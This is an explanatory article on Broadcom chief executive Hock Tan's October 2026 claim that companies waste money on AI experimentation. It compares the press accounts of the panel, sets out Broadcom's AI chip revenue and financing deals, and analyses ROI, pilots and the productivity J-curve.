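# Hock Tan's October 2026 claim that companies are "wasting money" on AI experimentation

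## What Hock Tan said in Singapore

On 12 October 2026 Hock Tan, the chief executive of the American chip company Broadcom, told a conference in Singapore that most companies "cannot find any return on investment" from artificial intelligence (AI) and are "wasting money, spending tokens" as they try to understand it. He was speaking on a panel at the DBS Asia Future Forward Conference with Lip-Bu Tan, the chief executive of the chip maker Intel. The moderator was Tan Su Shan, the chief executive of DBS, the Singaporean bank that ran the event. *Wasting money, spending tokens* (Tan and Tan, 2026), published late that evening in The Business Times, a Singapore daily, gives the fullest account of the discussion.

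Hock Tan has run Broadcom since 2006, when it was called Avago. The company sells networking processors and designs custom AI chips, each for one customer's workloads, so some of the spending he criticised becomes Broadcom's revenue.

This was the first time DBS had held the conference. In its announcement of 2 October, DBS (2026) expected some 700 senior business leaders, entrepreneurs and investors. The Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網, in *首屆星展亞洲峰會明登場聚焦AI*, described them as clients of the bank's corporate and wealth management businesses. The theme was AI, and the other speakers included Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, and TikTok's chief executive, Shou Chew. Hock Tan was therefore speaking to people who buy AI for their companies or invest in it, and probably to a fair number who do both.

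### Tokens, pilots and return on investment

A token is the unit of text, roughly a short word or part of one, that AI models read and write. Providers charge by the token, both for the text an employee sends, such as a contract and a request to summarise it, and for the text the model produces. A single question costs very little, but the bill grows when thousands of employees ask questions all day. It grows faster still with AI agents, which plan and carry out several steps of a task by themselves, because they read and write more text at every step. Some companies pay a fixed monthly fee per user instead, so "spending tokens" is best read as shorthand for paying to use AI in general.

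A pilot is a limited trial of an AI tool before a company decides whether to use it widely. For example, an insurer might give fifty of its two thousand claims handlers an AI assistant for three months and compare their work with their colleagues' work. If the insurer likes the result, it can scale the tool, which means extending it to regular use across a function or the whole company. Much of what people call experimenting with AI is less structured. An employee might open a chatbot to see what it can do, and the company pays for the tokens even though nobody records the outcome.

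Return on investment (ROI) is the gain from spending, minus its cost, divided by its cost:

ROI = (gain − cost) / cost

Suppose a company spends $100,000 on an AI tool, including tokens, software and the staff time to set it up. If the tool saves work worth $130,000, the ROI is 30%. If it saves work worth $60,000, the ROI is minus 40%, even though the tool did something useful. If the company cannot put a value on the work, it cannot calculate an ROI. A manager could truthfully report that the company "cannot find" a return either because the tool lost money or because the company cannot tell whether it did.

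The panel also discussed two kinds of return. Hock Tan meant what companies get back when they buy AI. Lip-Bu Tan, according to Tan and Tan, meant what investors get back, and said they increasingly want to see a "real impact" for the large sums they have put in. The two can differ for a time, because an AI company can grow and reward its shareholders with money from customers who earn nothing from the product, at least until those customers stop paying.

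### The remarks in the fullest report

The speakers discussed where the next trillion dollars of investment in AI would come from. Hock Tan said that most companies have adopted AI in some form, but that their uses of generative AI (models that produce text, images or code) are still "subtle" and do not necessarily raise productivity. Apart from the word "subtle", this is the reporters' paraphrase. The remarks that Tan and Tan quoted directly are blunter. "Most companies out there cannot find any return on investment," he said, and "people are just wasting money, spending tokens, trying to understand (AI)". The reporters added the bracketed "AI".

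He then compared companies to a child in a games arcade whose parents hand over $10. The child spends it in ten minutes, "and you haven't learned anything". He added, "That's what's happening in enterprises today." The comparison would also fit an employee using a company's AI account, since the child is spending someone else's money, but Hock Tan applied it only to enterprises as a whole.

Tan made the comparison as part of an argument about whether the AI boom can last. So far the boom has centred on hardware suppliers, whom he likened to the sellers of "picks and shovels" in a gold rush. "If there're only picks and shovels, this phenomenon will not sustain," he said. He thinks the future value of AI probably lies with the companies that build frontier models, the most capable models of their day, because these companies could take over the role of today's software firms. Businesses that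 pay for AI and get nothing from it are a problem for that view, because the model builders need their money.

### How the reports differ

Several other journalists reported the same remarks, but their versions do not match. *Intel, Broadcom CEOs flag AI industry challenges at financial event* (Deutscher, 2026) covered the panel on the day for the technology news site SiliconANGLE. The American business magazine Fortune published *They are in a casino* (Osmonbekov, 2026) on 15 October. A shorter version ran the next morning in *The problem with AI buyers (and investors)*, an issue of Fortune's technology newsletter edited by Nusca (2026). The Business Times returned to the subject two weeks after the conference in a news analysis, *AI spending needs real productivity gains to sustain boom* (Lim, 2026).

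| Report | What the parents give the child | What companies are doing wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tan and Tan, 12 October | "$10" | "wasting money, spending tokens, trying to understand (AI)" (quotation) |
| Deutscher, 12 October | "$10 of tokens" | Pilot projects make up a sizable portion of AI labs' enterprise revenue (paraphrase) |
| Nusca, 16 October | "$10 of tokens" | "wasting money" (quotation) on experiments instead of working out where AI pays (paraphrase) |
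| Lim, 26 October | "S$10" | Many are just spending money on tokens to understand AI (paraphrase) |

The versions of the arcade story differ only slightly. If Hock Tan said "$10 of tokens", he was punning on arcade tokens and AI tokens, but the first Business Times version at most implies the pun. Lim's "S$10" specifies Singapore dollars. In every version the money is gone in ten minutes and the child has learned nothing, so a reader can rely on the substance of the comparison without knowing the exact words.

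The four reports very likely rest on only two independent records of the panel, one from The Business Times and one from Bloomberg. The American broadcaster CNBC may be a third, since Fortune also relied on its coverage. The arcade quotation is the same in SiliconANGLE and in Fortune's newsletter apart from punctuation and one closing sentence, and both outlets drew on a Bloomberg report of the panel. *博通CEO：许多AI投资者如同赌场赌徒*, by 李 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, summarised the Bloomberg and CNBC reports together. According to that summary, quite a few companies are still at an experimental stage, buying AI services that they have not managed to turn into real productivity gains.

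The paraphrases differ more seriously on what companies are doing wrong. The Business Times has Hock Tan saying that companies are still trying to find uses of AI that generate a return, and spending money on tokens as they search. Fortune has him saying that they are experimenting *instead of* figuring out where AI generates returns, which would mean they are hardly searching and would make his complaint one of carelessness. His quoted words, "trying to understand", fit The Business Times' version better. "Experimentation", in Fortune's subheading, is the magazine's own word.

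"Pilot projects" is likewise Deutscher's paraphrase, and no report puts the phrase in quotation marks. It narrows the claim, because a pilot is a trial that ends in a decision, and plenty of the spending Hock Tan described may have had no such plan. The paraphrase also counts companies ("most companies"), whereas he was describing an amount of money, a "sizable portion" of the revenue of AI labs (the companies that develop the models).

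The headline of Fortune's newsletter presents AI buyers, and then investors in brackets, as one "problem". The original article's headline was only about investors, whom Hock Tan had likened to gamblers in a casino, and his criticism of buyers came well down in the text. He made both remarks, but the newsletter combined them into a single problem.

Tan aimed some of his criticism at the sellers of AI. By Deutscher's account, he said the labs should acquire more customers who can realise a return on their spending on inference, which is the running of a finished model to produce answers. 李 similarly reported him saying that model developers need customers who actually benefit from the technology, and that they cannot depend on experimental spending for long. This partly explains why he raised the matter on a panel about investment, since he was describing a weakness in the labs' customer base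 at least as much as he was criticising the customers.

Accounts of what Hock Tan said about investors conflict. Bloomberg reported that he compared AI investors to casino gamblers, while the Hong Kong Economic Journal reported that he spoke only of investors who sell on short-term data. A recording would settle the wording, and because of the conflict MarketWatch's reporter asked Broadcom and DBS for a recording or transcript. MarketWatch's *Was Broadcom CEO bullish or bearish on AI?* (2026) appeared the morning after the panel without one, and two days later Fortune was still crediting Bloomberg for the remark. Nobody seems to have disputed the arcade comparison in this way, but the conflict is a reason not to rely heavily on any single word that only one outlet reported.

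### Three claims in one remark

The remarks combine three claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

The claim that most companies find no return has the firmest basis in the quotations. It concerns the number of companies, so a small firm counts as much as a multinational. But "most companies out there" could refer to every business in the world, to those that have adopted AI, or to the large organisations people usually mean by "enterprises", the word he used at the end of the arcade story. The second reading fits The Business Times's report best, because there he was speaking of companies that already use AI. On that reading, the claim would be wrong if more than half of those companies could show gains above their costs. If most of them had not measured their gains, it would be literally true that they "cannot find" a return, but that would be little evidence about whether AI is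 worth the money.

The quotations give less support to the claim that the spending is largely experimental, which rests on the phrase "trying to understand" and on the reporters' paraphrases. The claim is about money, so counting companies does not test it. Suppose nine firms each spend $10,000 on trials and a tenth spends $1 million on an AI tool its staff use every day. Nine in ten firms are experimenting, but about 92% of the money goes to regular use. Surveys of how far companies have got with AI can therefore produce very different results from bills and usage records.

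The harshest claim is that the experiments teach companies nothing, and it depends entirely on the arcade comparison. Taken literally, it is almost certainly too strong, since a company that tries AI on its invoices and finds too many errors has learned something. A more reasonable reading is that companies learn too little to spend the next $10 any better. Testing this would require following companies over time to see whether those that experimented dropped the uses that failed, extended the ones that worked, and eventually earned a return. The absence of a return today does not settle the question, because learning comes before the gains it makes possible. The word "wasting" also depends more on this claim than on the other two, because money that brings useful knowledge but no immediate return is not obviously wasted.

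In practice, one of these claims can be true of a company when the others are false. A company may have finished its trials years ago and put AI into daily use, but still lose money on it. Another may still be running many experiments and have no financial gains yet, but be learning quickly. Hock Tan's child in the arcade fails in all three ways, which makes the comparison memorable but a poor guide to how often the failures occur together.

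### What he left unsaid

In the published accounts, Hock Tan gave no figures to support his claim. He cited no study, named no company that had wasted its money and did not explain how he knew what most companies find. Fortune's newsletter added a survey by the consultancy McKinsey alongside his remarks, but nothing suggests that he had it in mind. As reported, the claim is the impression of an executive who deals with the largest buyers of AI hardware and less directly with ordinary corporate users.

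He also spoke of frontier models "that can create a lot of value", and said the results so far at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, point to "a lot of potential revenue growth". According to a Reuters dispatch, which KSL ran as *Broadcom CEO says biggest hurdle in AI-fuelled tech growth is capital*, he added that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic have shown they can generate significant revenue from their latest models. He expected demand for computing capacity to exceed supply for years, possibly into 2030. He complained only about what companies were getting from AI "today", and none of the reports quotes him telling them to stop buying it.

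## Why a chip seller cares whether AI buyers earn a return

Broadcom sells chips to the companies that sell tokens, so it gets paid whether or not an insurer or a law firm ever earns anything from AI. But Hock Tan is concerned about those buyers because the money for the chips ultimately comes from them. He is not reported to have described the whole chain of payments, but his remarks on the panel cover each step.

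Companies that buy tokens and consumers who pay for chatbots help fund frontier labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The labs need chips to train and run their models, and they buy them, lease them or rent time on them from cloud companies such as Google. Customers' payments do not yet cover the full cost, so investors and lenders supply the rest and expect revenue to catch up. If most companies are only experimenting and stop when their budgets run out, revenue may not catch up. Investors would then have less reason to fill the gap, and the labs would order fewer chips. According to 李, Hock Tan warned that demand for computing could slow markedly if customers adopt advanced models more slowly than expected or if the models stop improving.

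This is why he thinks sellers of "picks and shovels" cannot sustain the boom alone, and that the lasting value lies with the builders of frontier models. If a model can do the work of a company's accounting or customer service software, the lab that built it can compete for money the company already spends every year. That spending is much steadier than a budget for experiments, but the company will switch only if the model does the job well.

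He used OpenAI as an example of how far the labs still have to go. Its annualized revenue, which is current sales projected over twelve months, had reportedly reached $50 billion at the end of September. "For now it's still losing money because they're spending a lot on training," he said. Osmonbekov put that spending at more than $25 billion for 2026. His point was that fast growth shows customers are willing to pay, but not that they will pay enough to cover the cost of the models.

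Anthropic's finances look better. Deutscher cited a Financial Times report that the company's gross margin is above 80% and that it was on track for a second straight quarter of positive adjusted operating income. The margin excludes revenue shared with sales partners and training costs, which Hock Tan blamed for OpenAI's losses. Even so, it suggests that a lab can sell tokens for several times what they cost to produce. A lab can earn that margin even when the tokens don't benefit the customer, at least until the customer notices.

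### Capital and the casino

Hock Tan said that capital "might be the biggest constraint" on the AI industry, ahead of chips, memory and electricity. According to 第一财经, a Chinese business news outlet, he reasoned that the industry has hit one supply bottleneck after another in the past two years, but suppliers are adding capacity. He thought the memory shortage might end in a year, and the shortage of wafers, the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips, in 2028 or 2029. Electricity should become easier to get as new infrastructure opens. But every new factory and data centre that relieves a physical shortage uses up more capital.

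Investors had already shown some reluctance. Firmus, an Australian data centre company backed by the chip maker Nvidia, withdrew its stock market listing on 9 October, three days before the panel, after weak demand for the shares. The panel's moderator, Tan Su Shan of DBS, also said that markets were reassessing the risks of AI financing, according to 李.

In Bloomberg's version of the casino remark, which Osmonbekov quoted, Hock Tan said, "A lot of investors have no clue what they are investing in." He added that they "set very extreme expectations" and then find that "it's almost like they are in a casino". The Hong Kong Economic Journal's version concerned only short-term sellers, such as those who had reacted to OpenAI's sales figures the week before, according to MarketWatch. Bloomberg's version reads as a warning about a bubble, and the Hong Kong one as a complaint about nervous sellers.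 Both fit his argument about capital because investors who do not understand what they own are likely to pull out at the wrong moment, and the labs need their money for several more years.

### A shortage that may last until 2030

Hock Tan forecasts that demand for computing will exceed supply until 2029 or even 2030. That is compatible with the claim that most buyers get nothing for their money, because the labs order chips years ahead, based on the revenue they expect and the capital they can raise. Today's orders are therefore weak evidence of whether today's customers are earning a return.

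A shortage also protects the seller from some loss of demand. If customers want 130 units of computing and suppliers can deliver only 100, demand could fall by a fifth, to 104, and suppliers would still sell everything they make. Disappointed buyers could therefore cancel a good deal of AI spending before Broadcom's sales fell.

The forecast is harder to reconcile with his remark about capital. If the labs could not raise the money for chips, the chips would pile up and there would be no shortage. Both can be true only if they apply at different times, or if "demand" means what the labs would like to buy rather than what they can pay for. He most likely means that supply limits the industry now and capital could limit it later, which would also explain why he said "might be".

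### Broadcom's revenue and customers

Broadcom had earned about $68 billion from AI chips since late 2023, by Osmonbekov's count from its earnings reports. Nearly a quarter of that, $16.7 billion, came in the three months to 2 August 2026 (Broadcom, 2026). This was more than three times the figure a year earlier and made up 56% of the company's total revenue for the period. *Broadcom Q3 Results*, the trade publication CRN's report on the earnings call, gives the forecasts for later years.

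| Period | Broadcom's AI chip revenue |
|---|---|
| Quarter to 2 August 2026 | $16.7 billion |
| Quarter to 1 November 2026 (forecast) | $21.7 billion |
| Fiscal year 2026 (forecast) | $58 billion |
| Fiscal year 2027 (forecast) | $115 billion |
| Fiscal year 2028 (forecast) | $230 billion |

A few very large customers account for most of this. According to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* (2026), they include Google, whose AI processors Broadcom supplies and helps to design, and the two leading labs, Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic uses the Google processors and should become the biggest customer for custom AI chips in 2027. The industry measures such orders by the power the chips will draw, and Broadcom plans to deliver 1 gigawatt of chips to Anthropic in 2026 and 5 in 2027, with perhaps 10 more in 2028. OpenAI, which has its own chip, Jalapeño, should be the second-biggest customer.

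Broadcom's forecast for 2028 is more than four times OpenAI's annualized revenue in September 2026. Google can pay for its share out of its other businesses, and chips last for several years, so the labs do not have to earn the whole sum in one year. But they would have to grow very fast, or borrow heavily, for Broadcom to reach its forecast. Broadcom's list of risks includes the loss of significant customers and changes in the timing and volume of their orders.

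### Lending customers the money for chips

Broadcom is also helping the labs borrow. On 9 June Broadcom (2026) announced a financing platform with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone. The platform is meant to pay for more than 20 gigawatts of computing through 2028 for labs including Anthropic and OpenAI. The first deal raised $35 billion to provide Anthropic with a little over 1 gigawatt. At that price, 20 gigawatts would cost nearly $700 billion.

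Investors pay for the chips and lease them to Anthropic, according to TNW's *Broadcom seeks more than $60bn in debt to fund AI chips*. Broadcom provided a backstop, a promise to support the debt if things go wrong, which earned the safer portions an investment-grade rating and so a lower interest rate. Those portions were $6 billion and $24 billion (Quartz, 2026), so Broadcom backed about six-sevenths of the deal. Campbell and Pau, reporters at The Information, called this a risky way to boost demand for Broadcom's chips. They wrote that Nvidia has used similar methods but has more money. Broadcom held $24 billion in cash at the start of August and owed $59 billion of its own.

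A second Anthropic package, of $60 billion, was on the market by early October. Reports then differed on a further financing for OpenAI's chips:

- On 8 October 第一财经's *博通计划为OpenAI定制芯片项目融资逾500亿美元* (2026) put it at more than $50 billion, with Apollo and Blackstone among the lenders in talks.
- Later that day 龙, in *博通拟为OpenAI筹集300亿美元债务融资，AI算力扩张加速转向杠杆化*, cited Bloomberg's figure of about $30 billion in debt. Bloomberg's sources said that no formal process had begun and the plan could change.
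- On 13 October 龙, in *英特尔和博通CEO同日警告：资本已成AI最大瓶颈，ROI比芯片更短缺*, returned to the figure of more than $50 billion and said the companies expected a preliminary agreement by the end of the year.

The higher figure is the more recent, but it described a deal that nobody had signed.

These loans give Hock Tan a much more direct interest in what AI buyers get for their money. If Anthropic's customers stopped paying and Anthropic could not keep up its lease payments, Broadcom would lose future orders and might also have to repay debt on chips it had already sold.

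### VMware as an alternative to tokens

Broadcom's software business VMware, which it bought in 2023, could gain if companies became dissatisfied with paying for AI by the token. VMware's main product lets a company run its own data centre as a private cloud. The company can run an openly available AI model there and use it as much as the hardware allows. It still has to pay for the servers, electricity and VMware licence, but it doesn't pay an AI lab for each token.

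Broadcom does market VMware partly on these grounds. A survey it published in 2026 found that 56% of enterprises planned to run AI models in regular use on private clouds, and that 97% of IT leaders complained of wasted cloud spending. These figures come from Rallies' *Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone Launch $35B AI XPV Platform with 20GW Capacity*, a brief item on an investing site. Broadcom sells private clouds, so it has an obvious reason to publish such numbers. Hock Tan used similar language in Singapore when he said companies were "wasting money" on AI experimentation.

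VMware probably doesn't explain Tan's remark. He doesn't mention it in any of the reports on the panel. Broadcom's software division, which sells VMware and other products, brought in $8.75 billion in the August quarter, about half as much as AI chips. Its revenue grew by 29%, while AI chip revenue more than tripled. If Tan drove companies away from the labs to sell them private clouds, Broadcom would lose far more in chip sales than it gained in software.

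### Does his position make the claim more credible?

People usually give more weight to a statement that goes against the speaker's interest. Hock Tan sells chips to the labs, and he told a room of business leaders and investors that the labs' customers are wasting their money. This hardly looks like a sales pitch, so he probably believes it. But he risked little by saying it, because his sales for the next two years depend on a few customers who have already made their plans, and in the same discussion he said that demand would outrun supply for years. Even if he is sincere, he could be wrong about what happens inside ordinary companies.

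The remarks may also have helped Tan. Some analysts on the September earnings call had found his forecast conservative, and a chief executive in that position benefits if investors decide they expected too much. He also told the analysts that Jalapeño runs frontier models at half the cost of a graphics processor, the kind of chip Nvidia sells. A use of AI that loses money at today's prices might be profitable at lower ones, so complaints about poor returns support the case for cheaper chips.

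His need for lenders, however, gives him a reason not to make the claim. Calling capital the main bottleneck is natural at a bank's conference while Broadcom is arranging tens of billions of dollars in loans, but lenders would hardly want to hear that the final customers get nothing for their money. His interests conflict, and they are a poor guide to whether the claim is true.

### How executives and markets responded

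Lip-Bu Tan agreed about capital and its cost, and said that "in the longer run, people want to see the ROI". He added that Chinese models such as DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM cost less per token, are spreading very fast and are "good enough" for some uses. Lower prices would help the companies Hock Tan was worried about by raising the return on the same work, but would leave the American labs with less revenue to spend on chips. Lip-Bu Tan also had a stake in AI spending. His company, Intel, had raised about $20 billion by selling shares in August, and its processors are in demand because AI agents need them to run their tools.

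Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX was in talks to raise $40 billion for Nvidia chips, replied to the casino remark on X, "No crying in the casino." Rich Privorotsky, a trader at Goldman Sachs, said the press had taken the remark "wildly out of context", since both chief executives had reaffirmed that demand was very strong. The financial blogger Wolf Richter thought there was some truth in the remark, because nobody yet knows how businesses will profit from AI.

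On the day of the panel, the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index fell 2.7%, Intel 3.2% and Broadcom 1.9%, according to the Korean news site iNews24, which attributed the fall to profit-taking and worries about AI investment. Several commentators blamed Hock Tan, although his own company fell by less than the index. Some of the largest losses were in memory, where SanDisk dropped 6%. Both men had suggested on the panel that the memory boom might cool before the rest. In Seoul the next day, the memory makers SK Hynix and Samsung Electronics fell by about 7% and 5% during trading, iNews24 reported. The OpenAI sales figures and the failed Firmus listing had also unsettled investors in the days before the panel, so it is impossible to say how much of the fall was due to the remarks.

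## When is spending on AI experiments wasted?

A company has wasted its money on AI only if it gets too little in return, counting both the useful work and any lessons that help it spend better next year.

### The break-even point

When a company buys AI to save its employees' time, the spending pays if:

time saved × value of that time × share turned into useful output > token costs + integration costs + checking costs

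Integration means connecting the tool to the company's systems and training people to use it. Checking means finding and correcting the tool's mistakes. The share of saved time turned into useful output matters because an hour saved earns the company nothing if the employee spends it waiting for someone else's approval.

Suppose an employee costs a company $15,000 a month and uses $1,500 of tokens. If there are no other costs and all the time saved becomes useful output, AI has to save 10% of the employee's time to break even. If only half the time saved becomes useful output, AI has to save 20%. Adding $300 a month for integration and $450 for checking brings the total cost to $2,250 and the required saving to 15%, or 30% if only half the time becomes output. A cap on token spending keeps the required saving from growing, but a manager still has to find out whether the employee saves that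 much time.

An AI office assistant with a fixed monthly fee has to save far less to cover its cost. In 2024 the Australian Treasury tried out Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for Word, Outlook and its other office programs. The Treasury's *Evaluation of a trial of generative artificial intelligence (Copilot)* (2025) calculated that a mid-level official had to move only about 13 minutes a week from low-value to high-value work to cover the licence, or about 0.6% of a 37.5-hour week. The calculation leaves out training and checking, but even if the true cost were five times as high, the official would need to move only about an hour a week. The Treasury did not measure how much time its staff saved.

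The UK Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) compared 1,716 Copilot users with 2,535 colleagues who had no licence, and estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day, or about 4% of working time. For the employee in the example, that would be worth about $600 a month, which is well above the price of an office assistant but well below $1,500 in tokens. Hock Tan could therefore be wrong about cheap assistants but right about heavy use of AI agents, even within one company.

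The formula leaves out gains other than time, such as better work or a product the company could not have made before. The time is also hard to value. The employee's cost is too low if the company turns away customers for lack of staff, and too high if there isn't enough work to fill the day.

### Why saved time may not become profit

The most doubtful number in the formula is probably the share of saved time that becomes useful output. An employee who finishes a report an hour early might start another one, answer some emails or go home. The technology news site FST reported that participants in the wider Australian government trial saved about an hour a day on notes and administrative work, and that 40% of that time went to activities such as mentoring and team building. This may well be good for the staff, but at a company it would not show up in this year's profit.

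Britain's Department for Business and Trade offered its staff 1,000 Copilot licences for three months in late 2024. Most users saved some time, but the department found no evidence that this had made them more productive, according to Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025). The evaluation had no comparison group, so it could easily have missed a small improvement.

Time saved on one step can also be wasted when another step holds up the work. If a team writes code twice as fast but the same two people have to approve it, unapproved code piles up. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured this with data on more than 100,000 developers who use the code-hosting site GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier and compared their later output. The table gives their estimates for developers who adopted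 every type of tool up to the newest autonomous agents.

| Stage of the work | Output after adopting AI, as a multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions ready for users) | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. More new apps were appearing, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not grown. The extra apps may have been poor, or users may not have found them yet. The data do not cover software that companies write for their own use, which is where some of the buyers Hock Tan described would expect their return.

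The estimates imply an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one makes up very poorly for a shortage of the other. A simplified version of the model makes this easier to see. Let X be the amount of code and H the human work of reviewing and releasing it, with equal weights and both starting at 1:

output = (0.5X⁻³ + 0.5H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 comes from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1) / 0.25 = −3. If the amount of code doubles and the human work stays the same, output rises by 21%. Even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. Most of the gain comes from the first doubling, so a company that keeps buying tokens to write more code after that gains little until it speeds up review.

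A company can speed up review by checking less. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studies a company that told its developers to double their output. They reached the target after ten months, but by then each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests and increasingly approving them without comment. Some of the measured gain may therefore come from skipped checks. If errors got through, they will cost the company money later.

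*Queue & AI* (2026) examines how errors that come back can slow down a whole workflow even when AI makes the average task faster. Suppose an insurance claims handler receives one claim an hour on average, at random times, and each takes 45 minutes. With AI, nine claims in ten take 20 minutes, but the tenth goes wrong and takes four hours to sort out. The average time per claim falls to 42 minutes. But by the standard formula for this kind of queue, the average wait before the handler starts on a claim rises from just over an hour to nearly three hours, because other claims get stuck behind the ones that go wrong.

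Finally, competition can pass the gain on to customers. Suppose law firms charge $1,000 to review a contract, and AI lowers the cost of each review by $200. If every firm uses AI, they will probably undercut one another until the price is near $800, and earn what they earned before. A firm that compared this year's profit with last year's would find no return, but without AI it would have had to match the lower price at its old costs or lose the work. The fair comparison is with the profit it would have made without AI, which a company rarely knows.

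### Pilots as a way of buying information

A company that pays for a pilot is mainly buying information, so the work done during the pilot is a poor measure of its value.

A high failure rate does not prove that a company wasted its money on AI pilots. Suppose a company runs twenty pilots at $100,000 each. Eighteen fail completely, and the other two lead to uses of AI that yield $1.5 million each. The company has spent $2 million and got back $3 million, an ROI of 50%, although 90% of its pilots failed. With the same costs and yields, it would break even if only one pilot in fifteen succeeded.

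Now suppose that twenty companies each run one of these pilots. The total cost and the total gain are the same, but eighteen of the companies find no return. Hock Tan's statement about "most companies" would be true of this group, even though the money was well spent overall. Luck also matters for a company that runs all twenty pilots. If each pilot independently has a one-in-ten chance of success, there is a 39% chance that no more than one succeeds and the company loses money on a sensible programme.

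Decision theorists value information by how much it improves the expected outcome of a decision. Suppose a company could give an AI tool to all its staff for $1 million. It thinks there is a 30% chance that the tool will bring in $2.5 million and a 70% chance that it will bring in nothing. Buying the tool without testing it would lose $250,000 on average, so the company shouldn't buy it. A pilot that revealed whether the tool works would let the company buy it only if it does, for an average gain of $450,000 (30% of $1.5 million). The company should therefore be willing to pay up to $450,000 for the pilot, even though it will probably show that the tool doesn't work.

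### When the experiments teach nothing

Hock Tan would be right that a pilot wastes money if its result cannot change what the company does. In the last example, the pilot is worth nothing if the chief executive has already promised to buy the tool. It is worse than running no pilot if the people running it would call it a success whatever happened, because the company would then buy the tool and lose $250,000 on average.

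A company also learns little if nobody has decided what to measure. If it did not record how long a task took before it bought AI, it will struggle to work out how much time it saved. Martindale (2026), in *The AI tokenmaxxing party is crashing over spiraling costs*, reported on one leaked recording from a consulting firm, in which a speaker described leaders still asking "whether they're getting value from what we're spending".

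Even with good measures, a company needs something to compare the results with. The evaluators at the Australian Treasury (2025) settled their questions and the outcomes they hoped for before their Copilot trial, and surveyed participants before, during and after it. But all 218 participants had volunteered, and there was no comparison group. The trial also began the week after the government's annual budget, when the Treasury's workloads and stress might well have changed anyway. The evaluators suspected that people who disliked Copilot had stopped answering the surveys. The Department for Work and Pensions did have a comparison group, but it took no measurements before the trial and relied on what staff reported about themselves. A company that hands out AI accounts without planning how to evaluate them will know much less than either ministry.

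Unlike the child in Hock Tan's arcade analogy, the Treasury learned something from its imperfect trial. Only 22% of final survey respondents had used Copilot at least four or five times a week, and the clearest benefits were in basic administrative work. The evaluators recommended giving future licences first to staff who could show a likely benefit, and expanding in stages.

Employees may also learn from an experiment even if their company doesn't. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, the number of pull requests a developer produced rose by about 12% at first and eventually reached one and a half times its old level as the developer used AI more. A company that stopped after a month would have recorded the small gain and missed most of the benefit. The Treasury's trial lasted 14 weeks, and a Microsoft representative had told the project team that people could need up to 12 weeks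 to learn to use Copilot well.

A company's findings about a particular tool can also go out of date quickly. Microsoft was releasing new versions of Copilot during the Treasury's trial. A company that rejected an AI tool in 2024 knows little about the version on sale in late 2026, and may have good reason to pay for much the same experiment again.

### The productivity J-curve

A company may measure everything properly and still find no return for several years, because it is reorganising itself around the technology. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) presents an economic model of this delay. It treats AI as a general purpose technology, like steam power or electricity, that people can use almost everywhere and that keeps improving. To get much out of such a technology, companies have to redesign their processes, train their staff and sometimes change what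 they sell.

Their example is a company that wants its customers to order online. While employees build the ordering system and learn to run it, they are not producing goods. Their wages count as an input, but the company's new software and know-how do not count as output, so measured productivity falls. Later, these uncounted assets help the same number of employees produce more, and measured productivity rises faster than true productivity. On a graph, the dip and later rise look like a J.

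For a single type of investment, the model gives the size of the error:

true productivity growth − measured productivity growth = (λ/z − 1) × (zI/Y) × (g_I − g_K)

Here zI/Y is visible investment in the technology as a share of output, and λ/z is the full value, including the hidden part, of what companies build for each dollar of visible investment. The last bracket is how much faster investment is growing than the capital stock. Suppose every dollar spent on AI equipment comes with three dollars of unmeasured retraining and reorganisation, so that λ/z is 4. If visible investment is 1% of output and grows 30 percentage points a year faster than the capital stock, official figures will understate productivity growth by 0.9 percentage points a year. Once investment grows more slowly than the capital stock, the figures will overstate productivity growth.

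A company's accounts also treat most retraining and reorganisation as an expense in the year it occurs. So even if Hock Tan is right that most companies find no return today, they may not be wasting their money.

But the J-curve is not evidence that the hidden spending was worthwhile. A company that spent the same amount on a useless reorganisation would have the same dip and never recover. Brynjolfsson and colleagues assume that, at the margin, the hidden assets are worth what they cost to build. They estimate the value of these assets from share prices, by counting any rise in a company's market value beyond its visible investment. In the version of their paper published in 2021, they used this method to adjust US productivity figures for investment in computers and software. The method depends on investors knowing what they own, which Hock Tan reportedly doubts.

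The bigger objection is that anyone can use the J-curve to excuse a lack of results unless they say when the results will come. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention a lag of about a generation for electricity and half a century for the technologies of the British industrial revolution. Someone who allows AI fifty years can't be proved wrong in 2026. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also acknowledge a rival explanation for slow productivity growth, that the new technology's promise is unfounded. During the dip, the two explanations are hard to tell apart.

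Some recent work on AI has this weakness. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) places AI-assisted software development at the bottom of the J-curve, because companies have adopted the tools without good enough methods for specifying and checking the work. This fits the evidence on code review, but nobody can be sure where the bottom is until productivity has started to rise. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) says of the ROI that "it is there, but delayed", and allows that the lag can last 20 to 30 years. Its model is much more useful, because it puts most of the costs in the first 12 to 18 months and the gains between months 24 and 42. By that timetable, a company that started in January 2024 should have seen some gains during 2026 and most of them by July 2027, and if it has seen none by then, the J-curve no longer explains why.

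Brynjolfsson argued in early 2026 that gains from AI were already appearing in US productivity figures, according to The Decoder, which noted that he had co-founded an AI consulting firm. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes the rise in productivity mainly to employers shedding workers they had kept on after the pandemic began.

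Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give a reason to expect the gains to come slowly. They think AI will keep improving quickly, but that how fast people and organisations change will limit its effects on society more than the models' abilities will. Their essay, published in November to announce a new research organisation, states this view without testing it. They also consider how to ease such bottlenecks. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years, so they ask how drug testing could become faster.

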